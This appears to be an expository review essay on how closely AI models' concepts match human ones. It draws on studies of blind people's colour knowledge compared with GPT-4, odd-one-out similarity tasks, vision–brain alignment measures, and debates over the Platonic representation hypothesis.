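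All three gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colourful. To test for further agreement, the researchers subtracted the second object's estimate from the first's in each pair, and correlated the differences across the 30 pairs.

| Comparison | Correlation of differences |
|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.60 |
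| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.23 (not significant) |

GPT-4 resembled blind people more than sighted people, which would be expected if GPT-4 and blind people both rely on language where sighted people use visual memory. *Embodied language of emotions* provides similar evidence from a task in which people matched emotions to parts of the body. The answers of people born blind correlated with word patterns in Italian text at 0.38, compared with 0.29 for sighted people.

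Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text, but Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too. If images affected its answers, the test doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. However, Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, which suggests that images contributed little to its judgements of colour.

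GPT-4's explanations differed from those of blind people. One blind participant reasoned that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but its answer about the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had not seen any. Sighted people often explain their answers this way, and the model had learned to write as they do. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it reached its estimates.

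Models and blind people also differ in which colours they get right. Half of the blind participants in the 2021 study did not name yellow for bananas, but Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives the right colours even for aardvarks and axolotls. Smaller models make mistakes such as answering "green" for a banana, because writers are more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual. Blind people don't seem to make this kind of mistake. A model can memorise far more colour facts than a person hears in a lifetime, so it has less need to work out colours from what things are for. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 does any such reasoning. Unfamiliar objects like those on the imaginary island would be a better test, because a model could not have memorised their colours.

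### People born without hands

According to some theories, we recognise another person's action by silently imitating it with the parts of our brain that control movement. People born without hands or arms can't do this for hand actions, so studying them tests how far recognition depends on having performed a movement.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, studied eight people born without arms or with severely shortened or incomplete ones. The participants watched very short clips of an actress miming actions such as playing a guitar, and the clips were lengthened in steps until they could name the action. Although they had never performed the actions, they did not find them harder to recognise, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7 for 27 people with typical limbs.

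The result changed when the researchers showed the actor only as 12 moving dots. Each person saw 20 actions that depend on the arms, such as fishing, and 20 that don't, such as walking backwards.

| Group (median number recognised) | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| People born without typical arms (7) | 10 | 18 |
| People with typical limbs (27) | 14 | 17 |

The table leaves out the eighth person, who also had no legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when the actor was fully visible, so the difficulty was in recognising them from dots.

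Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier study of five of these people that vision alone could be enough, even for the dots. After testing three more participants, they now suggest instead that people recognise familiar actions by sight and use their own ability to move as a backup when sight is not enough. The sample is small and three people took part remotely, but the good scores for walking and similar actions make a general problem with the dots or equipment unlikely.

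Studies of pictured hands also have mixed results. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that people born without hands tell left hands from right in simple poses as well as other people do, but remember hand postures less well. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors in judging whether a hand was left or right than two-handed people or amputees.

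The findings are evidence against the strong claim that people must be able to perform an action to recognise it, but they are consistent with a body helping when information is poor. A model that learns from video may not need a body to recognise actions in clear scenes, so unusual or degraded scenes seem a better place to look for differences between the model and people.

### How far the analogy holds

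A person born blind has a body, other senses and a life among people. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that people can learn size and shape through touch as well as sight. Blind people's concepts seem to reflect this. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people mimed objects that can be handled as often as sighted people did, but mimed animals less often. Their reasoning about colour can also draw on experience. For example, a blind person who explains a manual's colour by saying that it should be easy to find knows what it is like to look for something.

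The studies show that people can understand colour without sight and actions without hands. But each study looks at people who lack one source of experience and still have others, which may make up for the missing one. Blind people can feel shapes, and people born without hands can watch others use theirs. The studies therefore don't show whether a mind can do without a body, or what a learner with no senses at all could understand.

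People born blind can understand how colours relate to one another and why things have the colours they do. The comparison therefore does support the narrower inference that a model's lack of sight is not enough reason to deny that it has this knowledge. Finding out whether it does requires testing the model itself, and the results from GPT-4 suggest that it has at least part of it. The inference does not extend to knowing what red looks like, because the studies of blind people give no reason to think that language conveys that to anyone.

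## Judging which of three objects is the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person or model compares three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody says what the choice should depend on, whereas the studies of word ratings and colour mostly asked about properties that researchers had chosen. Researchers have given the task to people, language models and vision networks, using the same 1,854 everyday objects.

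### From choices to dimensions

The third object affects which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. Someone who also sees a table will probably pair the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they may pair the milk with the wine. By varying the third object, researchers can estimate how similar two things seem across many contexts.

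There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the 1,854 objects, so researchers collect a small sample of choices and fit a model that predicts the rest. The model gives each object a list of weights, one per dimension. The weights can't be negative, and most are close to zero. To find the similarity *S* of two objects, the model multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that someone will pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving out *k*, is then:

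P(*i* with *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ))

Here is an example with invented weights on two dimensions:

| Object | Living | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1 | 1 |
| Frog | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 |

The similarity is 1 for the rose and frog, 2 for the rose and fire engine, and 0 for the frog and fire engine. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the frog as the odd one out 67% of the time, the fire engine 24% and the rose 9%. Without the "red" column, the fire engine becomes the most likely choice, at 58%.

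In a real study, the weights start out random, and a computer adjusts them until they make people's actual choices as probable as possible. We learn little about the rose from one choice, but thousands of choices that compare it with different things narrow down its weights. The final weights form a map of the objects. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it, so a dimension topped by strawberries, fire engines and stop signs would be named "red".

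### A model that reads and a model that sees

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared two models' choices with an existing set of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who had seen photographs of the objects. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 read the objects' names and short definitions. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets.

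The researchers described each model's choices with 66 dimensions. They chose that number to match an earlier analysis of the human data, so the equal numbers are not evidence that the models and people are alike. The content of the dimensions is better evidence. Sixty of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones were easy to name with a single label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension.

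Du and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's dimensions predicted 56.7% of its own choices and Gemini's predicted 63.4% of its own, where guessing would get 33.3%. These figures don't measure how well the models agree with people.

For a more direct comparison with people, the researchers had two smaller models judge every possible triplet of 48 objects. The correlation between the model's similarity table and the human one was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which saw pictures, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, which read descriptions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of a larger text-only model, Llama 3 70B, to predict people's choices. The predictions' accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling of about 68%, which is low because people often disagree about which object to leave out.

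Models given pictures do not always agree closely with people. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o made the same choice as people on 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

### What the text-only model lacked

GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colours such as white, red and black, or for shapes such as tubes and spheres, all of which appear in the human data. It made finer distinctions among kinds of things, for example between wild animals and livestock. Gemini had dimensions for roundness and for densely packed objects, but it also lacked separate dimensions for red and black.

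The missing dimensions don't show that GPT-3.5 had no information about colour. People saw a particular suit in a particular shade, while GPT-3.5 was given only a general definition of a suit. Du and colleagues found that a language model's choices were closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the individual pictures. GPT-3.5 may therefore have lacked information about the pictures, or had information about typical colours and not used it. Gemini was given the pictures, so its lack of separate dimensions for red and black is better evidence that it relies on different properties than people do.

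A map built from a model's answers may also differ from the geometry of its activations. For Llama 3.1, similarities based on its choices correlated at only 0.55 with those based on its activations. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that the map also depends on how researchers ask. Distances based on an older model's triplet choices explained 80% of the variance in distances based on people's triplet choices. When the same model rated pairs of objects instead, the figure fell to 14%. People's concepts kept much the same structure however researchers asked.

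### Comparing the dimensions with brain scans

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They first fitted models to estimate each scene's score on each dimension, so the results depend partly on those estimates. They used the dimensions from people's choices as a benchmark.

With RSA, Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's matched it about 60% as well. With encoding models, Gemini's dimensions did nearly as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's did 90% as well. The match was strongest in brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places.

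A good average match in these regions can hide important differences. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* examined units in artificial networks that respond selectively to the same categories as the brain regions. The brain's face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, and its place region responds less to a scene when there are people in it. The artificial units reproduced neither pattern. A shared preference for faces or places is therefore weak evidence that two systems process them alike, though the study did not test Du and colleagues' dimensions directly.

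### Vision networks and what things look like

Mahner and colleagues applied the same approach to VGG-16, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so for each triplet the researchers found the two photographs with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects.

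The analysis produced 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people. The human total differs from Du and colleagues' 66 because this analysis used a newer fitting method, described in *VICE* (2022). Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what a thing is or is used for) or a mixture, without knowing which system it came from. These ratings are the evidence that people rely mostly on what a thing is and VGG-16 more on how it looks. Four other networks also had a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

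Even dimensions that looked alike differed. The closest pair had a correlation of 0.80, and the rest matched less well. People's animal dimension consistently gave high scores to animals, but the most similar dimension in VGG-16 gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to some cages and mesh, perhaps because these look like things that often appear in photographs of animals.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which had most influenced each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Given a rose, a tulip and a hammer, for instance, a person might pick the hammer as the odd one out because it isn't a flower, while the network might pick it because it isn't colourful.

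People therefore fall between the two kinds of model, relying on how things look more than GPT-3.5 did and less than VGG-16 did. This suggests that the information a model receives and the task it learns affect which similarities it relies on, even when all the systems compare the same objects.

### Similar scores from different features

People and a network can make the same choices for different reasons and still have similar distance tables. Dujmović and colleagues warn about this mimic effect, which can arise when two features vary together in the pictures. For example, glossy balloons and light bulbs resemble each other in both shape and shininess, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so a system that compares only shapes could match one that compares only shininess.

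Dujmović and colleagues compared neural networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They trained the networks to classify pictures, each with a small added patch whose position revealed the object's category. The networks came to rely entirely on the patch and performed at about chance without it. When the distances between patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' brain activity, these networks matched the brain as well as normally trained ones did. With other arrangements, the match was much worse.

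Ordinary photographs don't contain patches arranged to imitate a monkey's brain, so the experiment shows only that a high score can be badly misleading. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a more natural example in a widely used set of recordings from monkeys that viewed objects on random backgrounds. They used four networks to predict the monkeys' brain activity, first showing the networks the same pictures the monkeys saw, and then the same objects on different backgrounds. With the backgrounds changed, the networks explained less than half as much of the variance in brain activity.

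The part of the score that came from backgrounds may still reflect a real similarity between the networks and a monkey's visual cortex, which could respond to backgrounds too. But researchers had used the score to measure how well networks model object recognition, and much of it did not come from the objects.

Testing with unusual images can also reveal relationships that don't show up with ordinary ones. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* compared 70 vision networks with human brain activity. In higher visual areas, networks that coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images also matched brain activity more closely, but only when the comparison used synthetic images instead of natural ones.

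### Relationships between brain regions

Höfling and colleagues' stricter test of vision models provides a different kind of evidence. It checks whether a model reproduces a brain region's pattern of similarities to other regions. For example, a good model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, should match V1 better than it matches later areas, which respond to more complex features.

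To measure this pattern, the researchers compared one person's brain activity in a region with another person's activity in every visual region. They also compared a layer of each model with every visual region, then correlated the two patterns. No model's pattern matched a person's as closely as another person's did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video by filling in missing parts, had the highest ordinary scores but did poorly on this test for most regions. With regression, these models matched V1 and higher areas about equally well.

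Some of the shortfall may arise because fMRI can blur activity in neighbouring regions together, which would make those regions look more alike in people but not in a network. However, the human patterns also resembled a separate map of the brain's nerve-fibre connections, especially in early visual areas, so blurring alone is unlikely to explain them.

These objections apply most directly to Du and colleagues' comparison with brain scans, which relied on ordinary scores and natural photographs. They also weaken any claim that VGG-16 sees as people do because its similarity table correlates with theirs, and Mahner and colleagues' own analysis is evidence against that claim. Visual confounds are less of a concern for GPT-3.5's resemblance to people in the odd-one-out task, because it saw no pictures. It could still have made human-like choices in a different way from people, such as by relying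 on which words tend to appear together.

### Training models on human judgements

Some vision models agree with people in clear cases without any training on human choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that models trained on captioned pictures, or on a very large collection of images, made almost no errors on triplets where people's choices were likely to be consistent. Models trained on ImageNet, the smaller collection used to train VGG-16, made many errors on them.

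In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to train vision models to represent things as people do where the two still differed. They argue that these models capture small differences, such as those between dog breeds, but not broad relationships, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard model, ViT-B, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

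The researchers started with a teacher model, SigLIP, a large model trained on pictures and text. They replaced each picture's activations *x* with *Wx* + *b*, and fitted *W* and *b* so that the similarities between pictures would predict people's odd-one-out choices and how uncertain people were about them. The adjusted teacher made the same choice as people 61.7% of the time, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

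They then used the teacher to produce far more judgements than they could have collected from people. They sorted the ImageNet pictures into broad groups, repeatedly drew two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each of the three as the odd one out. They then trained other vision models, the "students", to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

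To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority choice before and after training. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
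| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on triplets of broadly different things, where the weakest model had done little better than chance. The students could score above the human figure because a typical person sometimes disagrees with the majority. They also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. For broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

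Training also helped with tasks that did not involve similarity. Given one labelled example per category, the students classified pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because vision models misclassify them.

These gains are harder to explain by confounds than a similarity score is, because the models had to classify new pictures correctly. Some of the gains may have come from learning from SigLIP, itself a strong model, rather than from the human judgements. The evidence that the judgements mattered is clearer for similarity. When the human-aligned model disagreed with a version that lacked this alignment, every participant agreed more often with the aligned model.

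Two other ways of making models more human-like worked less well. Models trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures meant to reflect what people encounter in everyday life, had severe difficulty matching human judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learn from both language and images, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had before the extra training, but substantially worse than the students. More recent models may have narrowed this gap.

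The students became more like people without having bodies, and much of the information they needed was already in the teacher. The formula *Wx* + *b* can change how much each feature counts towards similarity, but it can't add information about a picture if *x* lacks it. The human judgements mainly supplied a way of weighting that information. People had also taken the photographs and written the labels and captions in the original training data, but the models had not learned to weight features as people do from that data alone.

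## Whether text, image and action models converge on the same structure

Muttenthaler and colleagues made vision models more human-like by training them on people's choices. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models should become more alike even without such training, because they all learn from data about the same world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, texts and pictures are like those shadows, and more capable models come closer to a shared statistical model of the reality behind them.

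Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with each other rather than with people. But if every capable learner ends up with much the same representation, people should have a similar one.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell roses from hammers can rely on colour, but fewer representations will work for one that also has to tell roses from tulips and predict which flowers will prick. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would leave less room for them to differ.

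They also show mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world. This world is a series of separate events, and each kind of data has exactly one symbol for each event, so a picture and a sentence about the same event carry the same information. Some models learn by telling apart things that occur close together from things that don't. With enough data, such a model represents the similarity of *a* and *b* (up to a constant) as their pointwise mutual information:

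PMI(*a*, *b*) = log(P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)))

Suppose roses appear in 10% of moments, thorns in 10%, and both together in 5%. By chance, they would appear together in 1% of moments, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 5, or about 1.6. If a camera and a diarist both recorded everything, roses and thorns would appear together equally often in the photographs and the diary. Models trained on either record would therefore learn the same PMI of 1.6.

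Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in a collection of small photographs. The arrangement roughly matched the one language models learn from text, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences rarely carry the same information. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. The researchers suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how closely models trained on them can agree.

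According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, put forward by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, a small amount of information can sum up nearly everything that matters at a distance about most things in the world. A litre of gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, provide this summary. Under the hypothesis, most learners will find roughly the same summaries, and everyday human concepts are mostly among them.

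Both hypotheses imply that AI models will share many concepts with people, but different evidence would count against them. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that as models improve, they will agree more about the whole pattern of similarities between things. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that learners find the same summaries. Two models could both have a concept of a rose but disagree about whether roses are more like tulips or brambles. Such disagreement is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis.

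### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each item *i*, they listed the *k* other items with the most similar activations in each model. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two lists, the score is the share of neighbours that appear on both, averaged over all *n* items:

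score = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. On average, the two models shared only about 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, a score of 0.135. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten would share about 0.1.

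In the original experiment, language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

Models agree more easily when the comparison set is small. Suppose the 1,024 pictures include one rose and only ten other flowers. The vision model and the language model will probably both list those ten as the rose's neighbours, even if one relies on petals and the other on gardening words. With millions of items to choose from, the vision model might list other pink roses photographed from above, while the language model lists captions that name the same variety. Both lists would be sensible, but they might share no items.

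Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets, up to 15 million captioned pictures from the web. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means the two models shared no neighbours for at least 92% of the items. Many of the matches remaining in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

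The test gets harder as the set grows, so scores were likely to fall somewhat. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two vision models or two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Scores therefore collapsed only in comparisons between text and images.

The score stayed about the same as the set grew when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in a set of 15 million. The original test compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured only whether models agree on which items are very broadly alike. The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models disappeared when the researchers compared ten neighbours in a set of a million, and returned when they compared the nearest 1%.

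Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. These models scored higher on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but their representations did not match DINOv2's more closely. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction. The comparison did not include newer vision models, so convergence might resume if both language and vision models improved.

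### Do longer captions close the gap?

Two vision models receive the same picture, but a language model receives only a caption that leaves out most of it. This missing information could explain some of the disagreement between vision and language models. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved agreement.

Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement between language and vision models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, RSA correlations between language and vision models were only 51% to 58% as high as those between vision models. Because Gemini wrote all the captions, the plateau may partly reflect which details Gemini tends to include.

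Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their results complicate this. When they compared only photographs of the same kind of thing, language models agreed with vision models 77% to 85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. When they compared only the averages for each kind, the figure was about 84%. By these measures, relative agreement was about as high for details within a category as for relationships between categories. It was much lower when a single ranking had to cover every pair of photographs.

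The researchers describe text and images as different *Umwelten*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word for the world as a particular animal perceives it, such as a bat's world of echoes or a tick's world of warmth. Here it means that models trained on different kinds of data arrange partly the same things in different ways, and that making the models larger need not make those arrangements converge. This use is looser than Uexküll's, because a tick perceives what matters to its survival, and nothing matters to DINOv2 in that way.

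### Correcting for model size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can also appear more alike by chance. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' full tables of similarities between items. It gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of units in a layer relative to the number of items. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raises this score. They usually have more layers too, which matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could score highly by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

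To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

In an invented example, a small model scores 0.40 and a large one 0.50, but shuffling gives a τ of 0.30 for the small model and 0.42 for the large one. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.70 and 0.08/0.58, both about 0.14, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

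Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the items' overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

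The result mainly concerns whether models become more similar as they become more capable. Models can have fairly similar overall arrangements without that trend, so the result doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues' finding that, after a similar correction, the CKA score between language and vision models was 83% to 92% of the score between vision models.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

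In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on how similar the items are. Either difference could explain why the measures gave different results.

To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. They linked all the items in each model into a network with the shortest possible total length, much as 1,023 roads could join 1,024 villages, and counted the links that two models' networks shared. After correction for chance and model size, this score also tended to rise with capability, and it correlated at 0.97 with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs.

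They then gave a shared neighbour or link less credit the more its length differed between the models. The credit was exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, network of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
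| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 6% | 6% |

A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but the rise in scores with capability also flattened for both neighbours and links, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the correlation of 0.97 suggests. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on nearest neighbours will share many links even if they arrange the larger groups differently.

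All three groups find that text and image models agree on neighbours more than chance would predict, and none finds strong evidence that the models converge on exact distances. They disagree about what the shared neighbours mean. Gröger and colleagues consider them evidence of local agreement, while You and colleagues see them as part of a wider structure. Koepke and colleagues reply to Gröger's group that an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are not local. The same objection applies to You and colleagues, whose main test uses the same 1,024 items. I find the objection convincing because the agreement largely disappears when the test set includes closer neighbours.

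### A model that learns to act

An agent that learns to act could provide a stronger test of whether experience changes how a model represents things. Milano and Nolfi trained a simulated agent that moves around a grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. It receives a picture of its surroundings and an instruction, such as "pick up the blue key", then chooses one of six actions, such as turning left or going forward. It learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations from a computer program. It had no other language training, so its representations of the instructions came entirely from learning what to do.

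The researchers then compared how the agent and other models represented 108 instructions. Measured on the 15 nearest neighbours of each instruction, the agent's agreement with three language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) was about 0.7. Agreement among the language models themselves was 0.83 to 0.93, and random vectors scored 0.13. This is evidence against the strict version of embodied cognition, which predicts incompatible representations.

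But 15 neighbours is 14% of the set, which makes this test much coarser than the one with Wikipedia pictures. When Milano and Nolfi compared only the nearest neighbour, agreement with the three language models fell to between 0.04 and 0.05, still several times the score for random vectors. The instructions also combine just six verb phrases, three objects and six colours. Each shares its verb phrase with 17 others, so a system that merely compared words might also agree with the language models, but they did not test such a baseline.

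The agent also depended on people. Part of its vision network had been trained on ImageNet photographs, and people had designed its world, vocabulary and demonstrations. It had no living body to maintain, and it moved by choosing among six symbols. The study shows that a model that learns to act need not arrange instructions in a wholly different way, but it didn't test what a lifetime of bodily movement adds.

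### Asking a text model to "see"

A language model's agreement with vision models also depends on what it is asked to do. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had trained only on text, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They then averaged each model's activations over the continuation it wrote, which was about 100 words long.

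Asking the largest model to "see" moved its representations closer to those of the image model DINOv2 and further from those of a model trained on sounds. Asking it to "hear" had the opposite effect. Neither request had these effects when the researchers used only the activations from reading the caption, so the change came from what the model wrote next.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. When the model wasn't asked to see the dish, it wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see it, the model described the rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods. The request could also reduce agreement, as it did for a map of a crater on Mars called Suess, when the model began writing speculation about Dr. Seuss.

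The improvement depended on sensory details that suited the scene. Adding ten random visual descriptions to each caption reduced agreement, as did removing the sensory language from what the model had written. In a separate test, a Qwen3 model answered questions about pictures using only their captions, and asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%.

The models therefore had information about how things look that they did not fully use when they read a caption. A text model had learned which visible details people mention when they describe a dish, and writing those details down helped it use them. This doesn't show that the model sees anything. The main picture test used only 1,024 items, so we don't know whether asking a model to "see" helps it make finer distinctions.

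### The world or the people who recorded it

Phillip Isola, who co-wrote both the Platonic hypothesis paper and the study of sensory prompts, says language and vision models agree because "they're both shadows of the same world". But people chose what to photograph and write about, so two models could both group roses together because roses form a natural group or because people treat them as a group.

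The choice of test data can increase the agreement between models. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain similar information by design (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation also depends on the data researchers feed into the model.

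Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on different kinds of data share a structure, but attribute it to how people experience and record the world. They give the example of dragons. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese equivalent is close to similar words, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Because dragons don't exist, this agreement can't come from dragons themselves.

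A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could fairly say that it accounts for dragons, because dragon stories and drawings are real events that a good statistical model of the world should include. But that would mean some of the structure models share comes from human culture, so we can't tell from convergence alone which parts would be there without people.

Agreement between models also doesn't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". Two models could share this ambiguous state and agree perfectly. Landau and Keren argue that researchers need to find out how the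 rest of the system uses the state, which is a reason to change activations as well as compare them.

In some studies, people have less influence on one side of the comparison. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of smell by Kumar and colleagues, which found that molecules with similar chemical features tended to have similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". The descriptions depend on human noses and words, but the chemical features don't, so the match is evidence that human language follows some structure in the world. It doesn't show that a learner without a human nose would group smells the same way.

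A more direct test would use recordings that nobody had selected or described. Researchers could leave cameras and microphones running in randomly chosen places, then train one model on the pictures and another on the sounds. If both models represented the same recordings as most similar, among millions, human choices about what to photograph and say could not explain the match. Ordinary cameras still record colour in three bands chosen to suit human eyes, so radar or chemical sensors would be even better.

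Researchers could also collect captions for the same photographs from speakers of languages that divide up colours, plants or family relationships differently, and train a separate model on text in each language. Groupings that appeared in every model would be more likely to reflect structure in the world, although they could also come from the human bodies that all the speakers share. Since the photographs would be the same, any groupings that changed with the language would have to come from the people describing them. Researchers can remove human examples altogether in games such as chess, which a program can learn by playing against itself.

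## Emotion concepts in a model without a body

When people are afraid, their hearts race, they breathe faster and their bodies release stress hormones. A language model can learn about this only from what people have written, so emotion is a hard test of how much a model can learn from text. The evidence so far is mixed. Models rate how pleasant or exciting words are much as people do, but they seldom mention inner states unprompted, and GPT-2 XL was bad at predicting brain responses to emotional sentences.

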